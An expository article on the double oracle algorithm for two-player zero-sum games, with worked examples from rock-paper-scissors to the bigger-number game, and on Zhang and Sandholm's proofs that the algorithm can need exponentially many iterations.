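# The double oracle algorithm: how it solves large zero-sum games, and what its iteration count says about a game's difficulty

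## Zero-sum games, mixed strategies and best responses

The double oracle algorithm finds optimal play in two-player zero-sum games that are too large to write out. It solves a small version of the game, finds each player's best response to that solution, adds those responses to the small game, and repeats until neither player can improve. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced it in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* for a robot that must cross a building while an opponent watches through sensors the robot cannot detect. Later researchers built on it to train programs to play the video game StarCraft and a short form of the board game Stratego. In practice it often stops after tens or hundreds of rounds, even on games with far too many positions to list. But Zhang and Sandholm (2024) constructed simple games in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double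 Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* on which it needs exponentially many rounds.

### The payoff table

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is always the other's loss. When each player has finitely many ways to play, one table holds the whole game. Each row is a plan for one player, each column is a plan for the other, and the number in a cell is what the column player pays the row player when those two plans meet. Rock-paper-scissors, at one point per win, has this table:

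| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Game theorists call such a table the *normal form* of the game. Each row or column is a *pure strategy*, a complete plan of play with no randomness. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and its *support* is the set of pure strategies that have positive probability.

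Suppose the row player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. On average she breaks even against rock, wins a quarter of a point per round against scissors and loses a quarter of a point against paper. A column player who knows these probabilities, but not her next throw, should throw paper every time. Paper is his *best response*, a pure strategy that does as well as possible against a given opponent strategy. He gains nothing by randomising, because a mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its pure strategies earn, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, expresses this in one line of algebra, where the best payoff against a mixed strategy is the largest entry in a list of expected payoffs, one for each pure strategy.

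A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players throw each shape a third of the time. Every reply to that strategy earns zero, and its support is all three throws. An *ε-equilibrium* is a pair from which neither player can gain more than ε by changing alone. If both players favour rock in the proportions above, each could gain a quarter of a point by switching to paper, so the pair is a ¼-equilibrium.

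*Exploitability* measures how much the players could gain by best-responding to each other's current strategies, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. Some papers use the term for the sum of the players' gains and others for the average per player, so figures for the same pair of strategies can differ by a factor of two. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls the sum NashConv and the average exploitability. For the two rock-lovers, NashConv is half a point and exploitability is a quarter. Computing either requires only the two best responses, not the game's solution, so researchers can use exploitability to track progress on games they have not solved.

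### The minimax theorem and the linear program

Now suppose the row player must announce her strategy before the column player chooses his. If she can announce only a pure strategy, the most she can guarantee is −1, because he answers rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. If he must announce a pure strategy first, the least he can hold her to is +1. Mixed strategies close this gap. If she announces that she will play each move with probability 1/3, she guarantees an average payoff of 0, and he can hold her to 0 by doing the same.

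John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap closes in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Write $A$ for the payoff table, $p$ for the row player's mixed strategy and $q$ for the column player's. The minimax theorem then states

$$\max_p \min_q \; p^\top A q \;=\; \min_q \max_p \; p^\top A q .$$

The number on both sides is the *value* of the game. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains why sophisticated players should expect the long-run average payoff to equal this value. If the row player earns less, she should switch to a strategy that guarantees the value, and if she earns more, the column player should switch. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each strategy gives its player the best available guarantee. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game therefore has the same value, and a player who has found one equilibrium strategy can use it whichever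 equilibrium the opponent has in mind.

Finding the best guarantee is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ now stand for the row player's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, and $v$ for the payoff that she can guarantee. She should maximise $v$ subject to

- $p - s \ge v$, in case he throws rock;
- $s - r \ge v$, in case he throws paper;
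- $r - p \ge v$, in case he throws scissors;
- $r + p + s = 1$, with none of the three negative.

The three left-hand sides add up to zero, so $v$ cannot be positive. If $v = 0$, all three differences must be zero, so $r = p = s = 1/3$. The column player's problem is the dual of the row player's linear program. The two programs have the same optimal value, and von Stengel derives the minimax theorem from this.

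A larger table only adds variables and constraints to the linear program, one variable per row and one constraint per column. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) covers both the ellipsoid method and the interior-point methods that achieve this. A two-player zero-sum game whose table fits in memory is therefore tractable. But with a third player, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, computing an equilibrium is PPAD-hard according to *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), which in practice means that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm and few expect one.

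### Why the table is usually out of reach

The linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the table, but the table can be exponentially larger than the rules of the game. A player who makes $k$ yes-or-no choices has $2^k$ pure strategies. In a game from Zhang and Sandholm, one player picks a bit in each of $k$ rounds while the other tries to guess it, and the guesser wins only by getting every bit right. The game's state consists of the round number and whether every guess so far has been right, so a thirty-round game has about sixty states. But each player has $2^{30}$ pure strategies, a little over a billion, so the table has $2^{60}$ cells. At one byte per cell, it would fill more than a million one-terabyte drives.

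The number of pure strategies grows even faster when players learn things during the game. A *sequential game*, also called an extensive-form game, has several moves and may have hidden information. An *information state* is everything a player knows when choosing a move. In poker it includes the player's own cards, the cards on the table and all the betting so far, but not the opponent's cards. A pure strategy is a complete plan, so it has to name a move for every information state.

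A player who makes five yes-or-no moves and sees one yes-or-no signal between consecutive moves has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 information states, and so $2^{31}$ pure strategies, over two billion. With ten moves she has 1,023 information states, and the number of pure strategies has 308 digits. The number of information states roughly doubles with each added move, and the number of pure strategies doubles with each added information state, which is why Zhang and Sandholm describe converting such games to normal form as doubly exponential.

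The same is true of real test games. Researchers like Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, because they can still compute everything about it exactly. It has 936 information states, according to *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on modelling poker opponents. Each state has at least two legal moves, so the payoff table has at least $2^{936}$ cells, a 282-digit number.

Programs solve Leduc hold'em by working through the tree of possible positions rather than the payoff table. One such program brought the exploitability below one millionth for the *StratFormer* experiments. In 1994, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel found a linear program for sequential games that takes time polynomial in the size of the tree. But trees can also grow too large for computers. Timbers and colleagues put the two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes at roughly $10^{14}$ decision points, the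 no-limit form at about $10^{160}$ and Go at about $10^{170}$.

Some classes of compactly described games cannot be solved in polynomial time. In a Boolean game, each player sets some yes-or-no variables, and a logical formula over all of them decides who wins. Ianovski (2014), in *DValue for Boolean games is EXP-complete*, proved that deciding whether the value of such a game reaches a given threshold is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists. Unlike most claims of intractability, this one does not depend on an unproven assumption.

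### Why a best response is easier

Fixing one player's strategy simplifies the other player's problem from a game to planning in an environment with some randomness. In one of McMahan and colleagues' maps, a robot faces an opponent who can put a sensor in any of four places, facing any of eight directions. The opponent's optimal strategy gives most of its probability to four of these placements, with weights 0.18, 0.42, 0.11 and 0.28. To respond, the robot's planner adds together the maps of what each placement can see, weighted by probability, so a square visible only from the second placement has a penalty of 0.42 and a square visible from none has no penalty.

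The best response is then the lowest-cost route to the goal, which an ordinary shortest-path search can find. If the robot's moves sometimes go wrong, *value iteration* can be used instead. It repeatedly recomputes the expected remaining cost at each position from the costs at the positions that can follow, until the values settle. As the map grows, the number of possible routes increases far faster than the computation needed to find the best one.

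Averaging the maps is valid only because the robot cannot tell when a sensor sees it. If it could, being seen in the first corridor would change the probabilities of the sensor's possible positions, and the best next step would depend on everything the robot had observed so far. McMahan and colleagues deliberately ruled this out because it would turn an easy planning problem into a partially observed one. The same difficulty arises whenever an opponent draws one plan from a mixture and the responder can observe some of its moves. The drawn plan is then a hidden part of the environment, and each observed move gives evidence about it.

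*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows how the difficulty of planning depends on what the planner can see. A Markov decision process is the standard model of one-player planning under chance. Planning takes polynomial time when the planner sees the full state, but it is NP-complete when the planner sees nothing of the state. McMahan's robot avoids this difficulty because it always knows its own position and only the costs are hidden. With partial observation the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, and even P versus NP was still open in late November 2026 (Maier, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, 2026). Researchers still treat PSPACE-complete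 problems as intractable in the worst case.

Computing a best response can therefore be hard. Computing an equilibrium is in general at least as hard, because a planning problem is a game whose second player has only one move, and in several kinds of game it looks much harder. In a Boolean game, finding a best response to a short list of opponent assignments is a weighted version of satisfiability, an NP-hard problem that most theorists believe is far easier than the exponential-time problems in Ianovski's theorem. Another example is a game that runs forever, in which both players see the full state and move at the same time. The one-player version can be solved in polynomial time. For the two-player version, Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* that comparing the exact value with a threshold is at least as hard as PosSLP, the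 problem of deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications ends in a positive number. PosSLP has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

When computing even one exact best response takes too much computation, a learning program can look for an approximate one. Timbers and colleagues trained such programs against fixed opponents and compared the results with exact best responses. In Leduc hold'em, against an opponent who plays at random, the exact NashConv is 4.74. Their learner reached 4.72 when it stored a separate entry for each position and 4.07 when a neural network had to generalise across positions. In a smaller version of Texas hold'em with about $4 \times 10^{13}$ information states, the learner recovered 99 percent of the exact figure against random play, but only 69 percent against an opponent who always calls. An approximate best response can miss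 a large part of what could be won from a very simple opponent.

Even an exact best response is not a solution. Paper is the best response to a player who favours rock, but a player who always chooses paper loses every round to scissors. To get from best responses to an equilibrium, one must collect several and mix them in the right proportions. Finding those proportions takes little computation while the collection is small, because it only means solving a small linear program. The total computation is then roughly the work of finding one best response multiplied by the number of best responses needed. In Boolean games that number cannot always be small unless solving a small number of satisfiability problems is enough to settle every problem solvable in exponential time, which hardly any theorist believes. Most games have no such theorem, which leaves open how many best responses a method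 must compute if it relies on them alone, and whether that number describes the game or the method.

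## How the double oracle algorithm works

McMahan and colleagues' method combines best responses in the full game with equilibria of much smaller games. Each player has a *population*, the set of pure strategies collected so far, which starts with one arbitrary strategy. The *restricted game* is the payoff table cut down to the rows and columns in the populations. Some papers call it the meta-game or the subgame. An *oracle* is any procedure that returns a best response to the opponent's strategy, and the algorithm needs one for each player, hence "double". The robot's oracle was a shortest-path search. The opponent's oracle calculated the expected payoff of every sensor placement and picked the placement with the largest.

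### One iteration

The row player receives $A(x, y)$ when row $x$ meets column $y$, and an average of $A(p, y)$ or $A(x, q)$ when one player uses a mixed strategy. The populations are $X$ and $Y$, and ε is the error the user will accept, possibly zero.

```
X ← {any row},  Y ← {any column}
repeat
    (p, q) ← an equilibrium of the game restricted to X and Y
    x* ← best response to q among all rows;     upper ← A(x*, q)
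    y* ← best response to p among all columns;  lower ← A(p, y*)
    if upper − lower ≤ ε, return (p, q)
    add x* to X and y* to Y
```

One pass through the loop is an *iteration*. The last pass counts too, although it adds nothing.

The algorithm finds the restricted equilibrium by solving a linear program. At iteration $t$ neither population has more than $t$ strategies, so the program's payoff table has at most $t^2$ entries, however large the game is. The algorithm uses only those payoffs and the two best responses. As Zhang and Sandholm point out, running it on a sequential game therefore gives the same result as running it on the normal form of that game.

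The two best responses also bracket the game's value. No row earns more than $A(x^*, q)$ against $q$, so a column player who plays $q$ never pays more than that on average, and the value cannot be higher. In the same way, a row player who plays $p$ always gets at least $A(p, y^*)$, so the value cannot be lower. (McMahan and colleagues have the row player paying, so in their paper her best response gives the lower bound. Lecture slides by Kroupa, in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, have her maximising, as in the pseudocode.)

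The gap between the bounds also measures how good the current pair of strategies is. The row player could gain $\text{upper} - A(p,q)$ by switching to $x^*$, and the column player could gain $A(p,q) - \text{lower}$ by switching to $y^*$. These gains sum to $\text{upper} - \text{lower}$, so the gap is the NashConv of $(p,q)$. Once the gap is at most ε, the pair is an ε-equilibrium.

### Why it ends at an equilibrium

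If $x^*$ is already in $X$, then upper equals $A(p,q)$, because $(p, q)$ is an equilibrium of the restricted game, so no row in $X$ has a payoff above $A(p,q)$ against $q$. Likewise, if $y^*$ is already in $Y$, lower equals $A(p,q)$. If both best responses are already in the restricted game, the gap is zero and $(p, q)$ is an equilibrium of the full game.

As long as the gap is positive, at least one best response is new, so a population grows. Because a finite game has finitely many strategies, the gap must eventually reach zero, at the latest when the populations hold every strategy and the restricted game is the full game.

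This proof doesn't show how quickly the algorithm stops, and it requires a finite number of strategies. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, studied games with infinitely many strategies, such as choosing a number between −1 and 1, where the payoff varies continuously. They proved that the algorithm still stops after finitely many iterations for every positive tolerance ε, but may run forever when ε = 0.

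Papers use different stopping rules, which can change the iteration count. In a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns where every payoff is zero, the gap is zero at once, so the rule in the pseudocode stops after one iteration. The version in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead repeats until no new best response exists. Every strategy in this table is a best response to any opposing strategy, so that version would run for 1,000 iterations if its oracle returned a new strategy whenever it could.

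### Rows and columns of a linear program

In the row player's linear program, rows are variables and columns are constraints. Leaving a row out of the restricted game fixes its probability at zero, which can only lower the payoff $v$ she can guarantee. Leaving out a column removes a constraint, which can only raise $v$. The restricted game can leave out both rows and columns, so its value can be above or below the full game's value.

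If the column player's best response is new, it is the missing constraint that the current solution violates most. If the row player's best response is new, it is the missing variable that would raise $v$ fastest. Operations researchers call adding the constraint "constraint generation" and adding the variable "column generation", and have used both on large linear programs for decades. *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014) introduces the double oracle algorithm in those terms.

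McMahan and colleagues developed the double oracle algorithm from a method by Jacques Benders, which he published in 1962, according to Aardal, Hurkens and Lenstra. Benders' decomposition splits an optimisation problem into a *master* problem over some of the variables and a subproblem over the rest. Solving the master problem gives a candidate solution, and solving the subproblem gives a constraint that the master problem was missing. The cycle then repeats with that constraint added.

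The 2003 paper begins with a *single-oracle* algorithm that applies this directly. The opponent has a short list of sensor placements, and the program includes all of them from the start. The algorithm adds the robot's routes one at a time. The master problem finds the sensor mixture that is worst for a robot limited to the routes found so far, and a shortest-path search then finds the best of all possible routes against that mixture.

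McMahan (2006), in *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability*, uses a graph to show how routes are added when the opponent has two placements. The horizontal axis is the probability of one placement, and the vertical axis is the robot's expected cost. Each route is a straight line, and the lowest line at each probability is the robot's best option. These lowest points form a curve that bends downwards, and the opponent wants its highest point. With three routes known, that point is at probability 0.7. A search for the robot's best route against that mixture finds a fourth, whose line cuts off the peak. McMahan adds that Benders' decomposition is a special case of Kelley's cutting-plane method and the dual of Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, which adds variables where Benders adds constraints.

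Because only one player's options are missing in this version, the restricted value is a true bound. Having fewer routes can't lower the robot's cost, so the master problem's value is always an upper bound on the cost, and it never goes up. People still use the one-sided version when one player has few options. *The Price of Covertness* (2026) plans routes for a vehicle that must avoid detection while moving through uncertain flows. Only finitely many of the defender's sensing allocations matter, but the vehicle has infinitely many routes, so the program adds routes one by one and reports the gap between the bounds as its certificate.

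The single-oracle algorithm needs too much memory when both lists are long. McMahan and colleagues consider an opponent who places two sensors among 100 possible positions, so there are 4,950 possible pairs. If a square seen by both sensors costs no more than a square seen by one, every pair needs its own map of costs. On their largest grid, 32 such maps took about 236 megabytes, so 4,950 would take about 36 gigabytes, but their computer had only half a gigabyte. With a second oracle, the program stores only the maps for placements in the population.

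Parts of the idea are older. The abstract of the 1972 paper *Computing Equilibria of Two-Person Games from the Extensive Form* proposes restricting the computation to the strategies that the players actually use and generating them as needed from the decision tree. Bošanský and colleagues trace a one-sided version to Koller and Megiddo, who in 1992 added one player's strategies to a linear program step by step.

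### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Both players start with Rock and compute exact best responses. The game is symmetric, so the two players have the same population at every iteration.

| Iteration | Each population | Both players play | Best response | Lower, upper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | −1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors | −1, 1 | 1 |
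| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | each with probability 1/3 | all three tie | 0, 0 | 0 |

At iteration 2 each player has only Rock and Paper. Paper beats Rock and draws with itself, so both play Paper all the time. Scissors always beats Paper, so the algorithm adds it to both populations, and the third restricted game is full rock-paper-scissors.

Exploitability is 1 at the start, 1 after the second restricted game and 0 after the third; NashConv is 2, 2 and 0 at the same points. A user who stopped after iteration 2 would have a strategy as exploitable as the initial one.

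The value of the restricted game is 0 in all three rows, so it does not reveal this. According to *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), double oracle programs more commonly stop when that value changes by less than a threshold between iterations. Here such a program would stop at iteration 2 and return Paper. The bounds are a better test and need no extra computation, since the algorithm has already found both best responses. But if an oracle returns a response that wins less than the true best response would, the gap looks smaller than it is.

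Exploitability can also rise between iterations. McAleer and colleagues give a game with three strategies, say a, b and c, in which b beats a by 1 and c beats b by 2. When both players start with a, the NashConv is 2. At the next iteration both switch entirely to b, and the NashConv rises to 4. Adam and colleagues note that the gap need not shrink steadily, even in finite games.

McAleer and colleagues' remedy, anytime double oracle, picks the mixture of each population that has the best worst-case result against all of the opponent's strategies, including those outside the opponent's population. In rock-paper-scissors at iteration 2, that mixture plays Rock one third of the time and Paper two thirds. It loses at most a third of a point per round on average, while pure Paper can lose a whole point. Exploitability then never rises, but the program has to solve games in which one side can use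 any of its strategies.

### A thousand useless strategies

If each player also has 1,000 useless strategies, which lose to Rock, Paper and Scissors and draw with one another, the table grows from 9 cells to 1,006,009, but the run from (Rock, Rock) does not change. Against any mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors, the payoffs of those three throws add up to zero, so at least one of them earns zero or more. A useless strategy earns −1, so it is never a best response, and the algorithm still stops after three iterations. McMahan and colleagues expected something similar in their planning problem, where a sensible run should never need to include a route with a loop in it.

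A bad starting strategy can add iterations. Let both players begin with the same useless strategy, called Dud. Rock, Paper and Scissors all beat Dud, so each player has three equally good best responses and needs a *tie-breaking* rule to choose one. Suppose both choose Rock. At iteration 2 they have Dud and Rock, and both play Rock. At iteration 3 they add Paper and play it, and at iteration 4 they add Scissors and reach the equilibrium. That is four iterations, one more than before, because Dud takes up a place in each population but is not part of the equilibrium.

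Suppose instead that the row player breaks the tie towards Rock and the column player towards Paper. The populations are no longer equal, and the run can take six iterations:

| Iteration | Row population | Column population | Row plays | Column plays | Restricted value | Lower, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dud | Dud | Dud | Dud | 0 | −1, 1 |
| 2 | + Rock | + Paper | Rock | Paper | −1 | −1, 1 |
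| 3 | + Scissors | no change | Scissors | Paper | 1 | −1, 1 |
| 4 | no change | + Rock | 2/3 Rock, 1/3 Scissors | 1/3 Paper, 2/3 Rock | −1/3 | −1/3, 2/3 |
| 5 | + Paper | no change | 2/3 Paper, 1/3 Scissors | 2/3 Paper, 1/3 Rock | 1/3 | −2/3, 1/3 |
| 6 | no change | + Scissors | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 0 | 0, 0 |

Some restricted games here also have more than one equilibrium. At iteration 2 the row player loses to Paper whether she plays Rock or Dud, and at iteration 3 the column player loses to Scissors with either of his strategies. The table uses Rock in the first case and Paper in the second, but a linear-programming solver might return a different equilibrium. The restricted value swings from one side of the true value, 0, to the other because the players take turns being short of options.

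Iterations 4 and 5 both have a gap of 1, but combining their bounds gives a smaller one. The row player's strategy from iteration 4 guarantees her at least −1/3, and the column player's strategy from iteration 5 holds her to at most 1/3. Together, these strategies have a NashConv of 2/3. For this reason, McMahan, in his thesis, and Bošanský and colleagues keep the best bound found so far on each side. With ε set to 0.7, keeping these bounds would end this run at iteration 5.

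### The most and the fewest iterations

If the game has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, the algorithm starts with one strategy per player, and every iteration except the last adds at least one more. It can add at most $n + m - 2$, so it stops within $n + m - 1$ iterations. Matching pennies, which has two rows and two columns, can reach this bound of three. Each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins if the coins match. If both players start with only heads, the row player already wins, so only the column player adds tails. In the second restricted game, the column player always plays tails, so the row player adds tails too. The third restricted game is the full game, so the algorithm stops there.

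The upper bound can still be over two billion iterations, as in Zhang and Sandholm's thirty-round guessing game. Bošanský and colleagues noted in 2014 that runs rarely come near the upper bound in practice, and that estimating the expected number of iterations remained an open problem.

The number of iterations also has a lower bound. Each iteration adds at most one strategy per player, so at iteration $t$ each player has at most $t$ strategies to mix. An exact run ends with an equilibrium made from these strategies, so if every equilibrium of a game requires at least one player to mix $s$ or more strategies, the run needs at least $s$ iterations. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses rock-paper-scissors as its example of a game in which the algorithm must enumerate every strategy. The lower bound for that game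 is three iterations and the upper bound is five. The run from (Rock, Rock) takes three.

In many games, the minimum number of iterations is far below the number of strategies. In three-finger Morra, each player shows one to three fingers and guesses how many the other will show. If exactly one player guesses right, that player wins the total number of fingers shown. There are nine pure strategies. Kroupa's slides give the optimal play, which always mixes the same three: show one and guess three, show two and guess two, and show three and guess one. An exact run therefore takes between 3 and 17 iterations, depending on the starting strategies and how it breaks ties.

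Both limits change if the populations start larger. *CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves long series of related inspection games, using a ranking model trained on games already solved to propose the starting strategies for the next one. A poor proposal cannot produce a wrong answer, because the bounds still come from best responses over all strategies. The upper limit on iterations now counts only the strategies missing at the start, and a run that begins with fifty strategies per player can end after one iteration at an equilibrium that mixes all fifty. Iteration counts from such runs are therefore not comparable with counts from runs that start with a single strategy per player.

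With ε above zero, the smallest ε-equilibrium sets the floor, and it may use fewer strategies than any exact equilibrium. If both players throw Rock a third of the time and Paper two thirds, neither can gain more than a third of a point by switching, so two strategies each are enough for a ⅓-equilibrium. The run from (Rock, Rock) doesn't stop at this equilibrium, because both players play only Paper at iteration 2.

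### What a count proves

If a run starts with one strategy per player and stops at iteration $t$ with no gap, it has found an equilibrium in which neither player mixes more than $t$ strategies. The existence of such an equilibrium is a fact about the game that doesn't depend on the run's starting strategies or how it broke ties, and anyone can check the equilibrium by computing two best responses. If the run stops with a gap of ε, the same holds for an ε-equilibrium. For example, a run that finishes after forty iterations on a game too large to list shows that forty pure strategies per player are enough to play that game to within ε, provided that the oracles return true best responses.

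A long run does not imply that every equilibrium of the game needs many strategies. For example, rock-paper-scissors can be given a fourth option, Abstain, which draws with everything. If both players always abstain, neither can gain by changing, so the game now has an equilibrium with one strategy per player. But if the algorithm starts at (Rock, Rock), it goes through the same three iterations as before. Abstain earns 0 against Rock, where Paper earns 1, and 0 against Paper, where Scissors earns 1, so the oracles never return Abstain before the gap closes. The record of the run is therefore the same for both games, although the simplest equilibrium needs three strategies per player in the original game and only one in the new game.

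The algorithm may keep running after it has found the strategies it needs. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) describes it as repeating until the populations contain the support of an equilibrium. They must contain one by the time an exact run stops, but the run may continue after they do. For example, if both players start with Rock and Abstain, every payoff in the restricted game is zero, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium of that game. If the solver returns Abstain for both players, the run ends. If it returns Rock for both, the oracles add Paper, and the run can last two more iterations, even though Abstain was an equilibrium strategy for each player from the start.

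In a game this small, the algorithm takes two more iterations than necessary. Zhang and Sandholm construct games in which each player has an optimal pure strategy, so one iteration could be enough, but the algorithm still needs exponentially many.

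## Proofs that it can need exponentially many iterations

It is easy to construct a payoff table on which the double oracle algorithm needs about one iteration per row. This alone is a minor problem, because the total work is still polynomial in the size of the table. It is serious when such a table has $2^k$ rows but comes from a game whose rules take only about $k$ lines to write down, because the number of iterations is then exponential in the length of the rules.

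Zhang and Sandholm built five games of this kind. They describe each one as a *partially observable stochastic game*. In each state of such a game, both players move at once, their moves and possibly chance determine the next state, and each player gets a signal about the state, which may carry no information. The size of the game is its number of states. The five games differ in structure and in how unfavorable the proof must assume the starting strategies and tie-breaking to be.

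### Guessing a string

The first of the five is the $k$-round guessing game described earlier, in which the guesser wins only by matching the picker's whole string. The winner scores 1 and the loser −1. The picker is "she" and the guesser is "he" below.

In the only equilibrium, both players choose uniformly among all $2^k$ strings. If she picks some string with probability above $1/2^k$, he can guess that string and do better than he would against the uniform mixture. If he guesses some string with probability below $1/2^k$, she can do better by picking it. An exact run must therefore end with all $2^k$ strings in both players' strategy sets, which takes at least $2^k$ iterations whatever the starting strategies and however the algorithm breaks ties.

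Zhang and Sandholm don't regard this as a good counterexample. Any method that writes its answer as a list of pure strategies would have to list all of them, so the double oracle algorithm is no worse than other such methods. It also finds an approximate answer quickly. When both populations hold the same $t$ strings, both players mix them uniformly and she scores $1 - 2/t$ on average. She could score 1, a gain of $2/t$, by picking a string he never guesses. She adds such a string and plays only that string at the next iteration. He then adds it too, so both hold $t+1$ strings and the gap has fallen from $2/t$ to $2/(t+1)$ in two iterations. With ε = 0.1, the run stops at iteration 39, when each player has twenty strings, whether the game has a thousand strings or a billion. For general ε, the number of iterations grows like 1/ε.

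That fast run depends on how her oracle breaks ties. While he is one string behind, every string outside his mixture earns her a score of 1, including the one she has just added and all those that neither player has used. If her oracle returns the string she already has, he catches up. If it returns an unused string, she stays one ahead and plays only her newest string, which would lose every time if he named it. The gap then stays at 2 until no unused strings are left. Random tie-breaking has nearly the same effect because almost all of the tied strings are unused. In a thirty-round game, the chance that it picks a string she already has even once in the first thousand iterations is below one in a thousand.

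### The bigger-number game

A better counterexample would have a small equilibrium that the algorithm takes many iterations to find, even approximately. In Zhang and Sandholm's *bigger-number game*, each player names a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. Equal numbers are a draw.

Both players should name $n-1$. That number never loses, so it guarantees at least 0, and 0 is the value because the game treats the players alike. It also wins against every other number, so an opponent who ever names anything else gives points away. The equilibrium is therefore unique and uses one pure strategy per player. (Zhang and Sandholm write it as $(n, n)$, although their numbers stop at $n-1$.)

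With $n = 8$ and both players starting at 0, the run goes like this:

| Iteration | Each population | Both players play | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 to 5 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 to 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Against 0, the number 1 earns two points and every higher number earns one, so 1 is the only best response. In the next restricted game 1 beats 0, so both players move up to 1, and the only best response is then 2. The run stops at (7, 7) after seven expansions. Exploitability stays at 2 until the last iteration and then drops to 0, so a user can't tell from it how far along the run is. The value of the restricted game is 0 throughout.

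A run that starts at (7, 7) ends immediately, because every other number loses to 7. If only one player starts at 7, the other adds it right away and the run ends at iteration 2. The algorithm is slow here only because it climbs one step at a time from its starting point.

Zhang and Sandholm prove that a random start doesn't usually avoid the climb. Let $m$ be the highest number that the opponent plays with positive probability. Any number above $m+1$ beats all his numbers by more than one, so it earns exactly 1. The number $m+1$ earns 2 against $m$ and 1 against his other numbers, so it earns more on average. A best response is therefore never higher than $m+1$, and the highest number in either population goes up by at most one per iteration. A player who doesn't yet have $n-1$ loses at least one point to it, so the gap is at least 1 and the run can't stop until both populations contain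 $n-1$.

A quarter of the time, both starting numbers fall in the lower half and the run needs more than $n/2$ iterations. The higher of two random numbers lies on average about two thirds of the way up the range, so the expected number of iterations is at least about $n/3$. For $n = 2^{30}$, that is more than 350 million iterations to find an equilibrium in which each player names a single number.

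The theorem also states that the restricted equilibrium and the best responses are unique at every iteration. This is true when both players start with the same number, but can fail otherwise. In the game with $n = 8$, suppose the row player starts with 0 and the column player with 5. By iteration 3 she has 0, 2 and 6, and he has 1, 5 and 7. She loses one point to 7 whether she names 0 or 2, and several mixtures of the two are equilibrium strategies for her. The lower bound still holds however ties are broken, because the limit of one step per iteration applies to every best response against every mixture.

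### How 3k − 2 states hold 2^k numbers

So far this is only an $n$-row table that needs about $n$ iterations. To get an exponential lower bound, Zhang and Sandholm set $n = 2^k$ and have each player announce a $k$-bit number over $k$ rounds, most significant bit first, with neither player seeing anything.

The game's state only needs to include the difference $d$ between the numbers formed by the bits so far. Each new pair of bits doubles $d$ and then adds −1, 0 or 1. Once $d$ reaches 2 it can only grow, since $2 \times 2 - 1 = 3$, so the row player is certain to finish ahead by more than one and the game can end there with a score of 1. The same applies to the column player once $d$ reaches −2. Play therefore continues only while $d$ is −1, 0 or 1, which gives three states per round, except for the first round, where $d$ is always 0.

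When 4 plays 3 (100 against 011 in binary), $d$ is 1 after the first bit, $2 - 1 = 1$ after the second, and $2 - 1 = 1$ after the third, so 4 wins two points. When 5 plays 3 (101 against 011), the last step instead gives $2 + 0 = 2$, so 5 wins one point.

The eight-number game thus has seven states, not counting the final outcomes, and the game with $2^{30}$ numbers has 88. Since the players see nothing, a pure strategy is a list of $k$ bits, and the normal form is the bigger-number table. The algorithm's run depends only on the normal form, so it still takes roughly $2^k$ iterations.

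The proof requires the state to be hidden. A player who could see whether she was level, ahead or behind could make each bit depend on it. She would then have $2^{3k-2}$ pure strategies instead of $2^k$, and the run would no longer be a climb through the numbers. The result does not depend on best responses being hard to compute. When both players start from 0, each faces an opponent who always names one known number, and the best response is to add one to it. The algorithm is slow on this game only because it needs so many iterations, and the next section describes methods that need far fewer.

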